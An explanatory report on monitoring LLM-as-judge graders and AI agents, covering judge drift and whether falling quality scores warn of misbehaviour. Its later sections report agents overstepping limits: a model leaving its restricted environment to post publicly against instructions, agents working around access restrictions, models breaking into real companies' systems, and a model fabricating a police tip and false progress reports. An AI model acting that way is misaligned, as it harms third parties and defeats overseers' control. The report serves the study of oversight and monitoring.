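| The judge | The provider updates the judge's model, or an engineer edits its prompt | Restore the old judge or adjust for the difference |
| The traffic | Late-parcel complaints surge in December, and the judge grades them badly | Improve the judge on those cases |
| The human standard | Reviewers become stricter about vague apologies | Update the rubric and re-grade old examples |

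Changes in the agent and the judge can also cancel out. If an update lowers the agent's true pass rate by three points while a more lenient judge raises the measured rate by three, the chart stays flat and nobody investigates.

### Judges that change without notice

A judge usually runs on another company's servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly tests of ten providers' 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests). In just over four months, the tests found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

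Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that an endpoint's uptime and latency can look normal while its provider changes the model's weights, numerical precision or hardware. Their monitor regularly sends the same prompts and compares the answers over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives because it uses prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output. Either method could alert the shop to a new judge model, but neither measures how much the grades have changed.

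Pinning the judge to a fixed version helps until the provider withdraws that version. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that Google had announced on February 26 that it would shut down a preview model on March 9. That was 11 days' notice, although Google's documentation promised at least two weeks.

The software around the judge can change the grades too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. If the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose sharply in some debates, but the researchers hadn't stored the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from that rule. They recommend keeping every raw reply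 and a record of whether the software could read it.

### What a new version does to the grades

A newer judge can be more lenient than the version it replaces, though teams often expect it to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models grade the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model seemed stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference nearly disappeared on the wider collection.

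The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone who read a few explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. If that score counted as a pass at the shop, the dashboard would show a sudden improvement in quality.

Newer versions aren't reliably more accurate either. Yang and colleagues found no significant gain in any of nine comparisons between neighboring releases of the MiniMax M2 series.

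Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before any switch, with three questions in a fixed order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still separate good cases from bad? | More than half of the cases get the same score, or good and flawed cases score almost alike | Don't use the new judge |
| Do the cases keep their order? | The two versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a second run | Re-score old cases, or keep the old judge |
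| Has the whole scale moved? | More than 10% of cases land on the other side of a cut-off | Adjust the scores |

The second question matters because a judge can give different scores to the same case on different runs. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the thresholds are conventions more than findings. The first warning sign needs adapting for pass/fail grades, because more than half of the cases often get the same grade. For those grades, the shop could instead compare how many known failures each version of the judge catches and how many sound sessions it wrongly flags.

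A small test set can misstate how much a judge has changed. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the test cases and by 0.73 on the wider collection. The two models placed 33% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off, and an adjustment based on the test cases reduced this to 19%.

### Re-scoring the same examples

Li's monitor, which combines a cheap judge with a strong one, also reports whether the system under evaluation changed, the judge changed, or nothing changed. The strong judge grades a sample of live items (30% in the main tests) and keeps re-scoring an anchor set, a fixed collection of examples that people graded before monitoring began.

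A change in the agent cannot affect the anchor sessions, because their transcripts and human grades are fixed. Suppose people passed 120 of the shop's 200 anchor sessions, and the judge passed 124 at the start. If the agent gets worse next month, its new sessions will get lower grades, but the judge should still pass about 124 of the anchor sessions. If it passes only 100 of them, the judge has changed.

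The monitor has one alarm for falling live grades and another for a change in the gap between the judge's and people's grades on the anchors. Both use the betting method described earlier. A stricter judge sets off both alarms, and the live one may go off first. The monitor therefore waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window, before it attributes a fall to the system:

- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within the guard window after the live alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed.
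- If the live alarm goes off and the window passes without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the system changed.
- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is that nothing changed.

In one run, the judge became stricter at item 300. The anchor alarm went off at item 735 and the live alarm at item 1,098, so the verdict that the judge had changed was correct. It would have been wrong if the live alarm had preceded the anchor alarm by more than the window length.

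Whether the anchors reveal a judge change in time depends on how often the judge re-scores them. With 200 anchors and one re-score for every five live items, the monitor attributed none of 60 simulated judge changes to the system. With 50 anchors and one re-score for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 to the system. Scoring more live traffic makes wrong attributions more likely, because the live alarm then reacts faster to the changed judge. A longer guard window reduces them. In tests with a stricter prompt, windows of 50, 150 and 300 items gave 29, 18 and 10 wrong attributions in 120 runs.

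### Li's results and costs

Li used two public datasets with human ratings, one of chatbot replies and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. In the version test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. In the prompt test, Li kept the judge's model the same but told it to be stricter, for example by choosing the lower of two scores when in doubt.

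| Result | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version identified | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge (300-item window) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Real decline in the system identified | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Judge wrongly said to have changed, when nothing had | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| False alarms from a common rolling test, when nothing had changed | 75% | 67% |

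The rolling test compares the latest gaps between judge and human grades with the original gap. It often seemed faster than Li's method, but in 16 of 60 runs on the chatbot replies, it raised an alarm before the judge had changed.

The new version was more lenient, so it raised the live grades. Because the live alarm responds only to falls, the monitor could hardly have attributed the change to the system. This makes the perfect score for that version less impressive. The stricter prompt is the better test because it lowered the live grades.

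In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the system had also got worse. Li counted "the judge changed" as the correct verdict for those runs too, because nobody can trust a live alarm based on a changed judge. The verdict therefore doesn't rule out a problem with the agent, and a company still has to re-check recent sessions with a judge it trusts.

With the cheap judge at an eighth of the strong judge's price, the monitor's cost as a share of using the strong judge on everything was roughly:

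0.125 (cheap judge) + 0.30 (live sample) + 0.20 (anchors) = 0.625

That is close to the measured 64% given earlier, but the 300-item window that produced the 110 correct attributions raised the share to between 68% and 71%. A version with a share of only 21% missed most real declines.

The anchors would be a much smaller share of the shop's bill, because the number of re-scores needed depends on how much the judge changed, not on traffic. The new version typically took 498 items to detect on chatbot replies. At one re-score for every five items, the shop would need about 100 re-scores, which would cost $10 with Fable 5.2. The shop could also have the judge re-score all 200 anchors for $20 as soon as a live alarm goes off, instead of waiting for a guard window to pass.

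These results come from short texts, not agent traces. A judge of traces can also change in how it reads tool calls or handles long sessions, and Li's experiments didn't test how well anchors detect those changes. The experiments also used simulated declines in the system. The anchor alarm pools all topics, so it is less sensitive to a judge that changes on only one kind of case.

That last limit matters most for misbehavior. If two of the shop's 200 anchors contained split refunds and a new judge version stopped recognizing them, the pass rate on the anchors would rise by at most one percentage point. The shop needs a group of anchors with known misbehavior, counted separately from the rest.

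### When the traffic moves and the judge doesn't

An unchanged judge can also become less accurate. Suppose the shop's judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sound sessions, but 10% of those about late parcels because it confuses the delivery date with the return deadline. When late parcels grow from 5% of traffic to 30% in December, the share of sound sessions it flags rises from 1.45% to 3.7%. The pass rate falls by about two points, although the agent works as well as before.

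The anchors can't reveal that the judge has become less accurate on current traffic, because it still gives the same grades to the same 200 sessions. Even if some of those sessions are about late parcels, the judge made the same mistakes on them at the start, so the gap between its grades and people's hasn't changed. Only new sessions that people have graded can reveal the problem.

An upgrade to the agent can have a similar effect. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to hard math problems. All the judges were worse at picking the correct answer from a pair when newer, stronger models had written both. Retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers improved them. The result may not apply to general models that get their rubric in a prompt, but a company that has trained its own judge should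 retest the judge whenever it upgrades the agent.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift as an unchanged judge's loss of agreement with the intended human grades as the cases change. Their remedy is a loop:

1. The judge grades incoming cases, and the system stores its grades with any human grades.
2. A controller decides when to recalibrate, either on a schedule or when the judge's recent error gets too large.
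3. The system selects stored cases with human grades.
4. An optimizer uses them to propose a new prompt, for example by rewriting the rubric or adding worked examples.
5. The judge continues with the new prompt if it does better on test cases, and otherwise keeps the old one.

The test of the loop used e-commerce chatbot conversations that people had graded from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each stream had 500 turns. The mix of high and low human grades changed abruptly after turn 214, and the next scheduled recalibration came at turn 265. The table shows the reduction in the judge's average error compared with the original prompt; a negative figure means the error was larger.

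| Judge and method | Just before the change | Just after | After the next recalibration | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, added rules and examples, then a new rubric | 58% | 7% | 5% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubric only (a different type of stream) | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |

Recalibration eventually helped, but most methods didn't regain their full earlier advantage. In the worst case, the recalibrated judge's error was about twice that of a judge using the unmodified prompt. The rewritten rubric had probably become too closely fitted to the earlier cases.

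The choice of test cases may explain why the first recalibration after the change had so little effect. By default, the system tested new prompts on the cases it had used for the previous recalibration. At turn 265, all of those cases came from before the change, so the test favored prompts that suited the old traffic. A company that recalibrates after a change should test the new prompt on sessions recorded after the change.

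Faster recalibration reduced the rubric method's overall error from 0.53 points on the fixed schedule to 0.47 when the controller acted on the average error over the last 20 human grades. But Kleinkop and colleagues gave the system an immediate human grade for every turn. If the shop's reviewers grade 100 sessions a week, 20 grades take more than a day, and by then the judge has scored thousands of sessions at 5% sampling.

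### When the graders change their minds

Fresh human grades are useful only if people still mean the same thing by a pass. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners as they wrote checks for a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. It found that people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to work out what those criteria were, which it calls criteria drift.

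Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," saw that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into the name "Nike" and had to decide whether to allow that.

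That study used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is long out of date, and each session lasted about an hour, so some criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behavior, and a new model behaves differently. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a grading scheme as they discover common mistakes.

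The same thing could happen at the shop after an upgrade. If the old agent often gave curt replies, reviewers may have passed any polite one. Once every reply is polite, they may start to fail those that don't give a refund date. The judge still uses the old rubric, so it now seems too lenient, although neither its model nor its prompt has changed. The anchors don't show the shift in the reviewers' standard because their human grades also reflect the old one.

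To check for this, the shop can have its reviewers regrade some old anchors without seeing the first grades. With this check, three comparisons distinguish the four causes if only one thing has changed.

| What changed | Judge's grades on old anchors | Agreement between judge and people on new sessions | People's new grades for old anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Same | Same | Same |
| The judge | Different | Usually lower | Same |
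| The traffic | Same | Lower | Same |
| The human standard | Same | Lower | Different |

In the first row, people also find more failures in the new sessions, which confirms that the work got worse. If nobody has changed the agent, the customers' requests may have become harder.

### A maintenance routine for the shop

The costs below assume that Fable 5.2 is the judge, at $0.10 per session, and that a person needs three minutes to grade one.

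| Task | When | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|
| The judge re-scores 200 anchors | Daily, and after every live alarm | $20 |
| People grade 100 random new sessions | Weekly | 5 hours |
| People re-grade 30 old anchors | Every three months | 1.5 hours |
| The old and new judges grade the same 1,000 sessions | Before each change of judge | $100, plus human review of disagreements |

The shop first pins the judge's model, prompt, rubric, transcript format and reply-parsing code, and stores all five versions with every grade. It also records when the provider plans to withdraw the model. Before relying on the anchor transcripts, the shop has the judge score them several times to measure how many verdicts change by chance.

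Fifty of the 200 anchors should contain known misbehavior, such as split refunds and invented approvals. The shop would almost certainly find no unauthorized refunds in a random sample of 200 sessions. With 50 bad anchors, if the judge's recall fell from 60% to 30%, it would catch 15 of them instead of 30, which is hard to miss. The shop can add newly confirmed cases later, as long as it records a new baseline each time.

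The weekly human sample is meant to catch changes in traffic that make the judge less accurate. If the judge normally disagrees with people on 4% of sessions, about 90 graded sessions give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Only about five of those sessions will be failures, which is too few to measure recall well, so the sample can't replace the bad anchors. If agreement falls, the shop revises the judge's prompt, tests it on the newest human grades and then reruns the anchors to check that the revision hasn't made the judge worse at anything else.

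When the provider announces a new version, the shop compares the old and new judges' grades on the same 1,000 recent sessions. The old judge's grades are already stored, so the shop can do this even after the old version is gone. Suppose the old judge passes 950 sessions and the new one passes 925, with 35 sessions failed only by the new judge and 10 failed only by the old one. People read those 45 sessions in a little over two hours and confirm 25 of the new judge's 35 failures and eight of the old judge's 10. The new judge therefore catches 17 more real failures and raises eight more false alarms. That is probably a good trade, though the comparison can't reveal failures that both judges passed.

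The shop then restarts its chart with a normal pass rate of 92.5%. If it kept the old 95%, the chart would probably raise an alarm within a day, and the team might roll back a healthy agent. The shop should also avoid updating the agent and the judge at the same time. If it has to update both at once, the old judge should grade the new agent's first sessions before the new judge takes over.

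## Whether falling scores come before misbehavior

Suppose the shop has ruled out its judge, its traffic and its reviewers, and the agent's pass rate really has fallen from 95% to 92%. The team should fix the agent, but it may also wonder whether unauthorized refunds are on the way. That depends on which of three claims is true:

- Poor work and misbehavior tend to occur in the same sessions.
- Average quality falls before misbehavior begins.
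- A judge that looks for misbehavior finds it before people do.

If agents broke rules only in sessions that were already going badly, poor work and misbehavior would occur together. But both could start on the same day, and then the average score would give no advance warning. The third claim doesn't require scores to decline.

No published study seems to have compared quality scores with resource metrics as warnings of misbehavior when both raise the same number of false alarms. Advani's comparison comes closest, but it didn't measure timing. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) reviews methods that try to predict failure while an agent is still working. Some add up the model's uncertainty over its steps, and others have a second model score each step. Nearly all predict whether the agent will complete its task. One comes closer to detecting misbehavior because it checks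 whether an action fits the user's intent before the agent carries it out. The evidence on the three claims therefore comes from related experiments and from companies' accounts of their own incidents.

### Poor work and misbehavior in the same conversation

The best evidence that falling scores and misbehavior go together comes from ChatGPT. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models read past conversations, find those in which the user's mood got worse, and work out whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

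This is an association, and the examples suggest that the mood usually changed after the violation. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, gave delivery times and made up progress reports, and the user grew frustrated after waiting for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user was annoyed to find the data gone. The worsening mood came too late to warn of the first false promise or the macro. If a judge had read the first conversation after an hour, the user's mood might still have helped cut the wait short, but Sheahan's judges worked on old conversations and the study didn't measure timing.

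A doubled risk is also of limited use for finding violations. Suppose that mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and that violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. That makes 20 violations in the first group and 90 in the second. A judge that read only the conversations with a worsening mood would miss 82% of the violations. It would not read the espresso-machine conversation, because that customer was delighted with the $240.

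Quality failures and misbehavior overlap partly because of how they are defined. The Model Spec covers style and helpfulness as well as honesty. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue. Sheahan counts this as a borderline violation, and the shop would count it as a quality failure.

The study gives stronger support to the idea that better judges find more problems. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. All three models are old by now, so current judges may do better still. Given only the conversations and no list of failures to look for, the judges also picked up known differences between versions of ChatGPT, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. That ability could help with failures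 that no rubric covers.

People can also mistake poor work for misbehavior. In November 2026 some users claimed that Claude was silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) points out that Anthropic had announced limits on Claude Fable 5.2's skills in some areas of AI development. Users had reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had earlier decided to weaken Fable 5's help with such work without telling them, and reversed the decision after criticism. A judge that saw only weak code couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, its developer had limited it, or it was working against the user. Asking the model wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model's apology, Breunig warns, isn't evidence of anything.

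### Early signs within a session

If quality declines before misbehavior, the decline might be visible within a single long session, and research on task failure gives some reason for hope. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 published failures of multi-agent systems. The faults usually entered early, mostly as bad decisions or invented facts about the state of the task, and often before the step that human labelers marked as decisive. In most runs, the trace contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. Agents or checks detected the problem in only a third of the runs, and in none of those did the response remove it.

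But all 95 runs had failed, so the study can't show how often successful runs also contain early faults. Suppose 10% of runs fail, and an early fault appears in 80% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones. An alarm on the first fault would catch most failures early, but only 13% of the runs it flagged would fail, compared with 10% of runs picked at random.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also finds that the first error tends to come early, and that agents' accuracy at each step doesn't recover afterward. A monitor that tracks only completed tasks can't detect the problem until the task has failed, because no single step looks unusual. The study recommends checking individual steps wherever a check takes few resources. In 21% of the study's runs, the agent produced output that the surrounding software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs. Ordinary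 code can count such outputs, so a resource metric might detect this kind of decline without a judge.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested directly whether early signs predict the outcome. They gave five open models questions that require long web searches and had each agent state its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. They also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The table shows how well the best of these signals separated failed runs from successful ones, on the same scale as CatchBench, where 0.5 is chance.

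| Share of the run completed | Score of the best signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | No higher than 0.60 |
| 90% | Below 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.85 |

The agent's stated confidence was the best signal throughout, and combining it with the other four didn't help. Li and colleagues think the main reason is that agents often drop one line of search and try another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Before the last switch, confidence had almost no relation to the final result, but within five steps after it the relation was moderate.

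An alarm on falling confidence would be a bad idea because it could lead an operator to stop a run that would have succeeded. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four steps as it tried different searches, then rose to 95% after it found the right man.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, restarting a finished run with low final confidence worked better than intervening partway through. That suits a research question, where a wrong answer loses only the time for another attempt, but the shop can't undo a refund by restarting the session. A judge's scores might work better than the agent's own confidence, but they would have the same problem, because a false start can look just like the beginning of a failure.

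None of these three studies measured misbehavior. The closest evidence linking declining work to broken instructions is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model also stayed aligned for longer. A judge that regularly checks whether the agent is still following its original instructions might therefore detect a decline before a serious violation. OpenAI doesn't report how often forgetting led to a violation or how long after the forgetting the violation occurred.

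### Excellent work and misbehavior

The best counterexample also comes from this model, which misbehaved while doing outstanding work. It had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had it compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a method that led to a significant improvement. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it left its restricted environment and posted them publicly on GitHub, as the contest's rules asked. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but six later record-setting entries cited it.

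A judge grading the quality of this work would have had good reason to give it full marks. Earlier models had, in effect, scored lower on persistence because they gave up on posting to GitHub when they couldn't get through. This model's persistence both improved its work and led to its misbehavior. A company that upgraded from an earlier model to this one might see its average score rise as the risk of misbehavior increased.

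Anthropic has reported a similar pattern. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company classes most of the unintended actions it disclosed in October 2026 as "persistence", meaning Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In several of Anthropic's more serious incidents, the model couldn't reach the system it was supposed to work on and looked elsewhere. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because an impossible task makes an agent more likely to exceed its limits (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

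So a refused request or an unreachable system may be a better early warning of misbehavior than a low score. Ordinary error logs can show both kinds of failure. If the shop's payment system rejects a $240 refund and the agent then issues three $80 refunds, the rejection appears in the log before any money is paid out.

Most rejections would end harmlessly, so the shop couldn't call an engineer for each one, but it could use them to choose which sessions to score. Suppose 2,000 of its 50,000 daily sessions include a rejected or failed call, and four of the five unauthorized refunds happen in those sessions. Scoring all 2,000 with Fable 5.2 would cost $200 a day and, at 60% recall, produce 2.4 true flags a day. Scoring a random 5% of all sessions would cost $250 a day and produce 0.15 true flags. The gain depends entirely on the assumed share of refunds that happen in sessions with a rejected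 or failed call, and no company has published that figure.

### Does the average fall first?

There is hardly any evidence on whether average quality falls in the days or weeks before misbehavior. Infrastructure faults and product changes lowered the quality of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 and 2026, so a fall in quality is often unrelated to misbehavior. The models that Vela and colleagues studied could also work well for a year and then fail abruptly.

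Serious misbehavior, like the shop's unauthorized refunds, can be too rare to noticeably change an average score. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found three serious incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. Even if a judge had failed all six, the pass rate would have fallen by only 0.004 percentage points. The average could warn of such incidents only if quality first declined in thousands of other runs, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it did.

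A proper test would need a record of daily scores before each of many incidents. Suppose a quality alarm gives one false alarm a month on average, and researchers count it as a warning if it goes off within seven days before an incident. If the alarm had no connection with misbehavior, the chance of such a "warning" would still be:

1 − e^(−7/30) = 21%

In a study of ten incidents, the alarm would come before at least three of them by chance about 35% of the time. It would have to come before at least five for that probability to fall below 5%. A company that has had one incident and remembers its scores dipping the week before therefore has very little evidence that falling scores give early warning of misbehavior.

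Collecting ten comparable incidents may become possible. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for disclosing unexpected or concerning behavior and presented six reports from the previous six months. Such reports would be much more useful for this purpose if they included the agent's quality scores and service metrics from the weeks before the incident.

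### A judge for OpenAI's coding agents

The evidence is better for judges that look for misbehavior itself. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the first five months of one such judge, which OpenAI uses to monitor the coding agents its employees use. The judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read whole sessions, including the agents' reasoning, and looked for actions that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's rules. It covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end.

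In tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to check each one. No real session reached the highest level, and many of the alerts came from employees testing the system. In one real case, an agent received an "access denied" error and tried several times to get around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Changing them made such cases less common, though some still occurred.

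The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported, as well as others that would probably have gone unnoticed. This is the most direct support for the claim that a judge finds misbehavior before people do. But Tarre gives no times for the sessions that employees reported, so it isn't clear whether the monitor or the employee caught those first.

A perfect record on employee reports is stronger evidence when there are more reports. If there were five, a monitor with a true recall of only 55% would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. If there were 20, it would need a true recall of 86% to have the same chance. Both figures apply only to the kinds of misbehavior that employees notice. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

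After OpenAI announced the monitor, a reader objected that employee reports were a low bar and asked how the company had tested the monitor against deliberate attempts to avoid detection. The OpenAI researcher who had shared the work replied that a model would first have to plan such an attempt, and that the monitor should detect the planning because current models' reasoning was easy to monitor. The researcher added that testing against deliberate evasion was now a high priority.

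The reply is reasonable for models that write their plans down, but the monitor's recall then depends on the models continuing to do so. The reply also leaves most of the objection unanswered, because a monitor can look perfect when it is compared only with the cases that busy employees happened to notice. Planting known examples of misbehavior in the traffic, as the shop would do with its 50 bad anchors, gives a much better measurement.

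Another reader worried about using OpenAI's latest model to watch agents built on similar models. The researcher agreed with the concern and said that several monitors, including older models, read each session. Using several monitors helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, and the evidence on panels of judges suggests that they often aren't.

### The long-running model and the pause

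OpenAI's experience with the long-running model is a better example of a warning that led to action. OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored internal use. During that period, the model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, gave the model more safety training and added a monitor that can pause a session and prompt the user to check it. The monitor reads the whole session as it develops because each step can look acceptable on its own, as with the three $80 refunds.

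OpenAI then re-ran a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and people judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The test favored the safeguards, because OpenAI had built them in response to these same failures. In the several weeks between the return of access and its July 20 report, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. The first version of the monitor interrupted users too often, so OpenAI has been adjusting it.

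This episode supports close monitoring of a limited release. It is weaker evidence that a judge detects problems quickly, because OpenAI doesn't say whether a model or a person noticed the first failures, or how long that took. OpenAI also doesn't mention a drop in the quality of the model's work before them.

### Incidents that Anthropic found months later

Anthropic's 2026 incidents show how long misbehavior can stay hidden in sessions that no judge has read. In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access enabled.

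| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | About seven months |
| The earliest of three incidents involving other Claude models | April | July 24 | About three months |

Anthropic started its review on July 23, only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents, and the evidence for them had been in the transcripts all along. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact.

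Sampling alone could explain a failure to find the four incidents, which involved seven runs. If a company scored a random 5% of its runs, it would have a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of including at least one of the seven. The judge would still have to detect the misbehavior in the runs it scored.

The people affected didn't provide an earlier warning either. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three companies whose systems the models had entered in the July cases, and neither had noticed. The fastest response came from the simpler automated security systems at PyPI, a public library of Python software, which removed a harmful package about an hour after a model published it. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

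The first review was incomplete because it relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the January incident only while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from evaluations, training and the logs of agents working under other agents, not from customers' use of Claude.

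The wider scan had two stages. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first stage was closer to a resource metric than to a quality score, and it made the second affordable. At the shop's price of $0.10 per session, a strong judge would cost about $920,000 for the selected transcripts and $48 million for all of them. The real transcripts were probably longer than the shop's sessions, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

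Runs of that length would have left time for a live monitor to act. Anthropic tested several such monitors on the three July incidents. Its new live monitors for escapes from test environments reliably caught the behavior. A classifier that checks each action in Claude Code would have blocked the model in two of the three incidents. A monitor based on the models' reasoning would have missed one.

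The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the public internet. These early flags don't show that the classifiers can predict misbehavior. The exercise itself was to break into a computer, so they would also flag models that stayed within the exercise. Anthropic doesn't use them in such evaluations because they flag too much. A chart of lead times alone would make them look like an excellent early warning because it would leave out these false alarms.

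People can also fail to act on a correct flag. When automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents.

### A false tip to the police

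In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more unwanted actions on real websites, which the company considers much less serious than the break-ins. They included submitting sensitive forms and accessing restricted data. In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

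The model's task was to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

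Resource metrics would probably have looked normal, because submitting a form takes a few ordinary steps. A judge that graded completion of the agent's example task could have passed the session, and so might one that checked only the listed prohibitions. The honesty item in the shop's rubric would have been the most likely to catch the problem, because nothing in the trace could support a claim to have seen a suspect.

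The website's filter marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Fortune, the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, which was 81 days after the model sent it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

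All of these cases came from tests or internal work, and the models in the cybersecurity exercises ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. The delays are therefore a poor guide to how soon a company would notice similar behavior in customer traffic. They do show that such behavior can go unnoticed for months when nobody reads the relevant sessions, even at a company that develops monitors.

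### Which signal could move first

The best signal depends on the type of failure. Only the first two rows of the table are based on experiments in which researchers knew exactly when the problem began.

| Type of failure | Signal that could move first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loops, or a tool returns errors | Tool calls, tokens and error counts | Tests with injected faults, such as Dubey's |
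| Ordinary work gets slowly worse | Quality scores, grouped by topic or type of server | Li's simulated declines; in Anthropic's routing incident, users noticed first |
| The agent reports a success that never happened | Code that compares the claim with the records | Advani's judges did little better than guessing, but nobody measured timing |
| The agent forgets its instructions in a long session | A judge that repeatedly checks them during the session | An observation by OpenAI, without figures |
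| The agent can't complete its task and works around a restriction | Rejected or failed calls, followed by a judge that reads the whole session | Accounts of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, with no false-alarm rates |
| The agent does excellent work but takes a forbidden action | A rule or judge that looks for that action; average quality may rise | One case at OpenAI |
| The agent does rare harm in sessions that nobody reads | Network logs, or the security filters of whoever is affected | PyPI's removal of the package and the spam filter on the police website |
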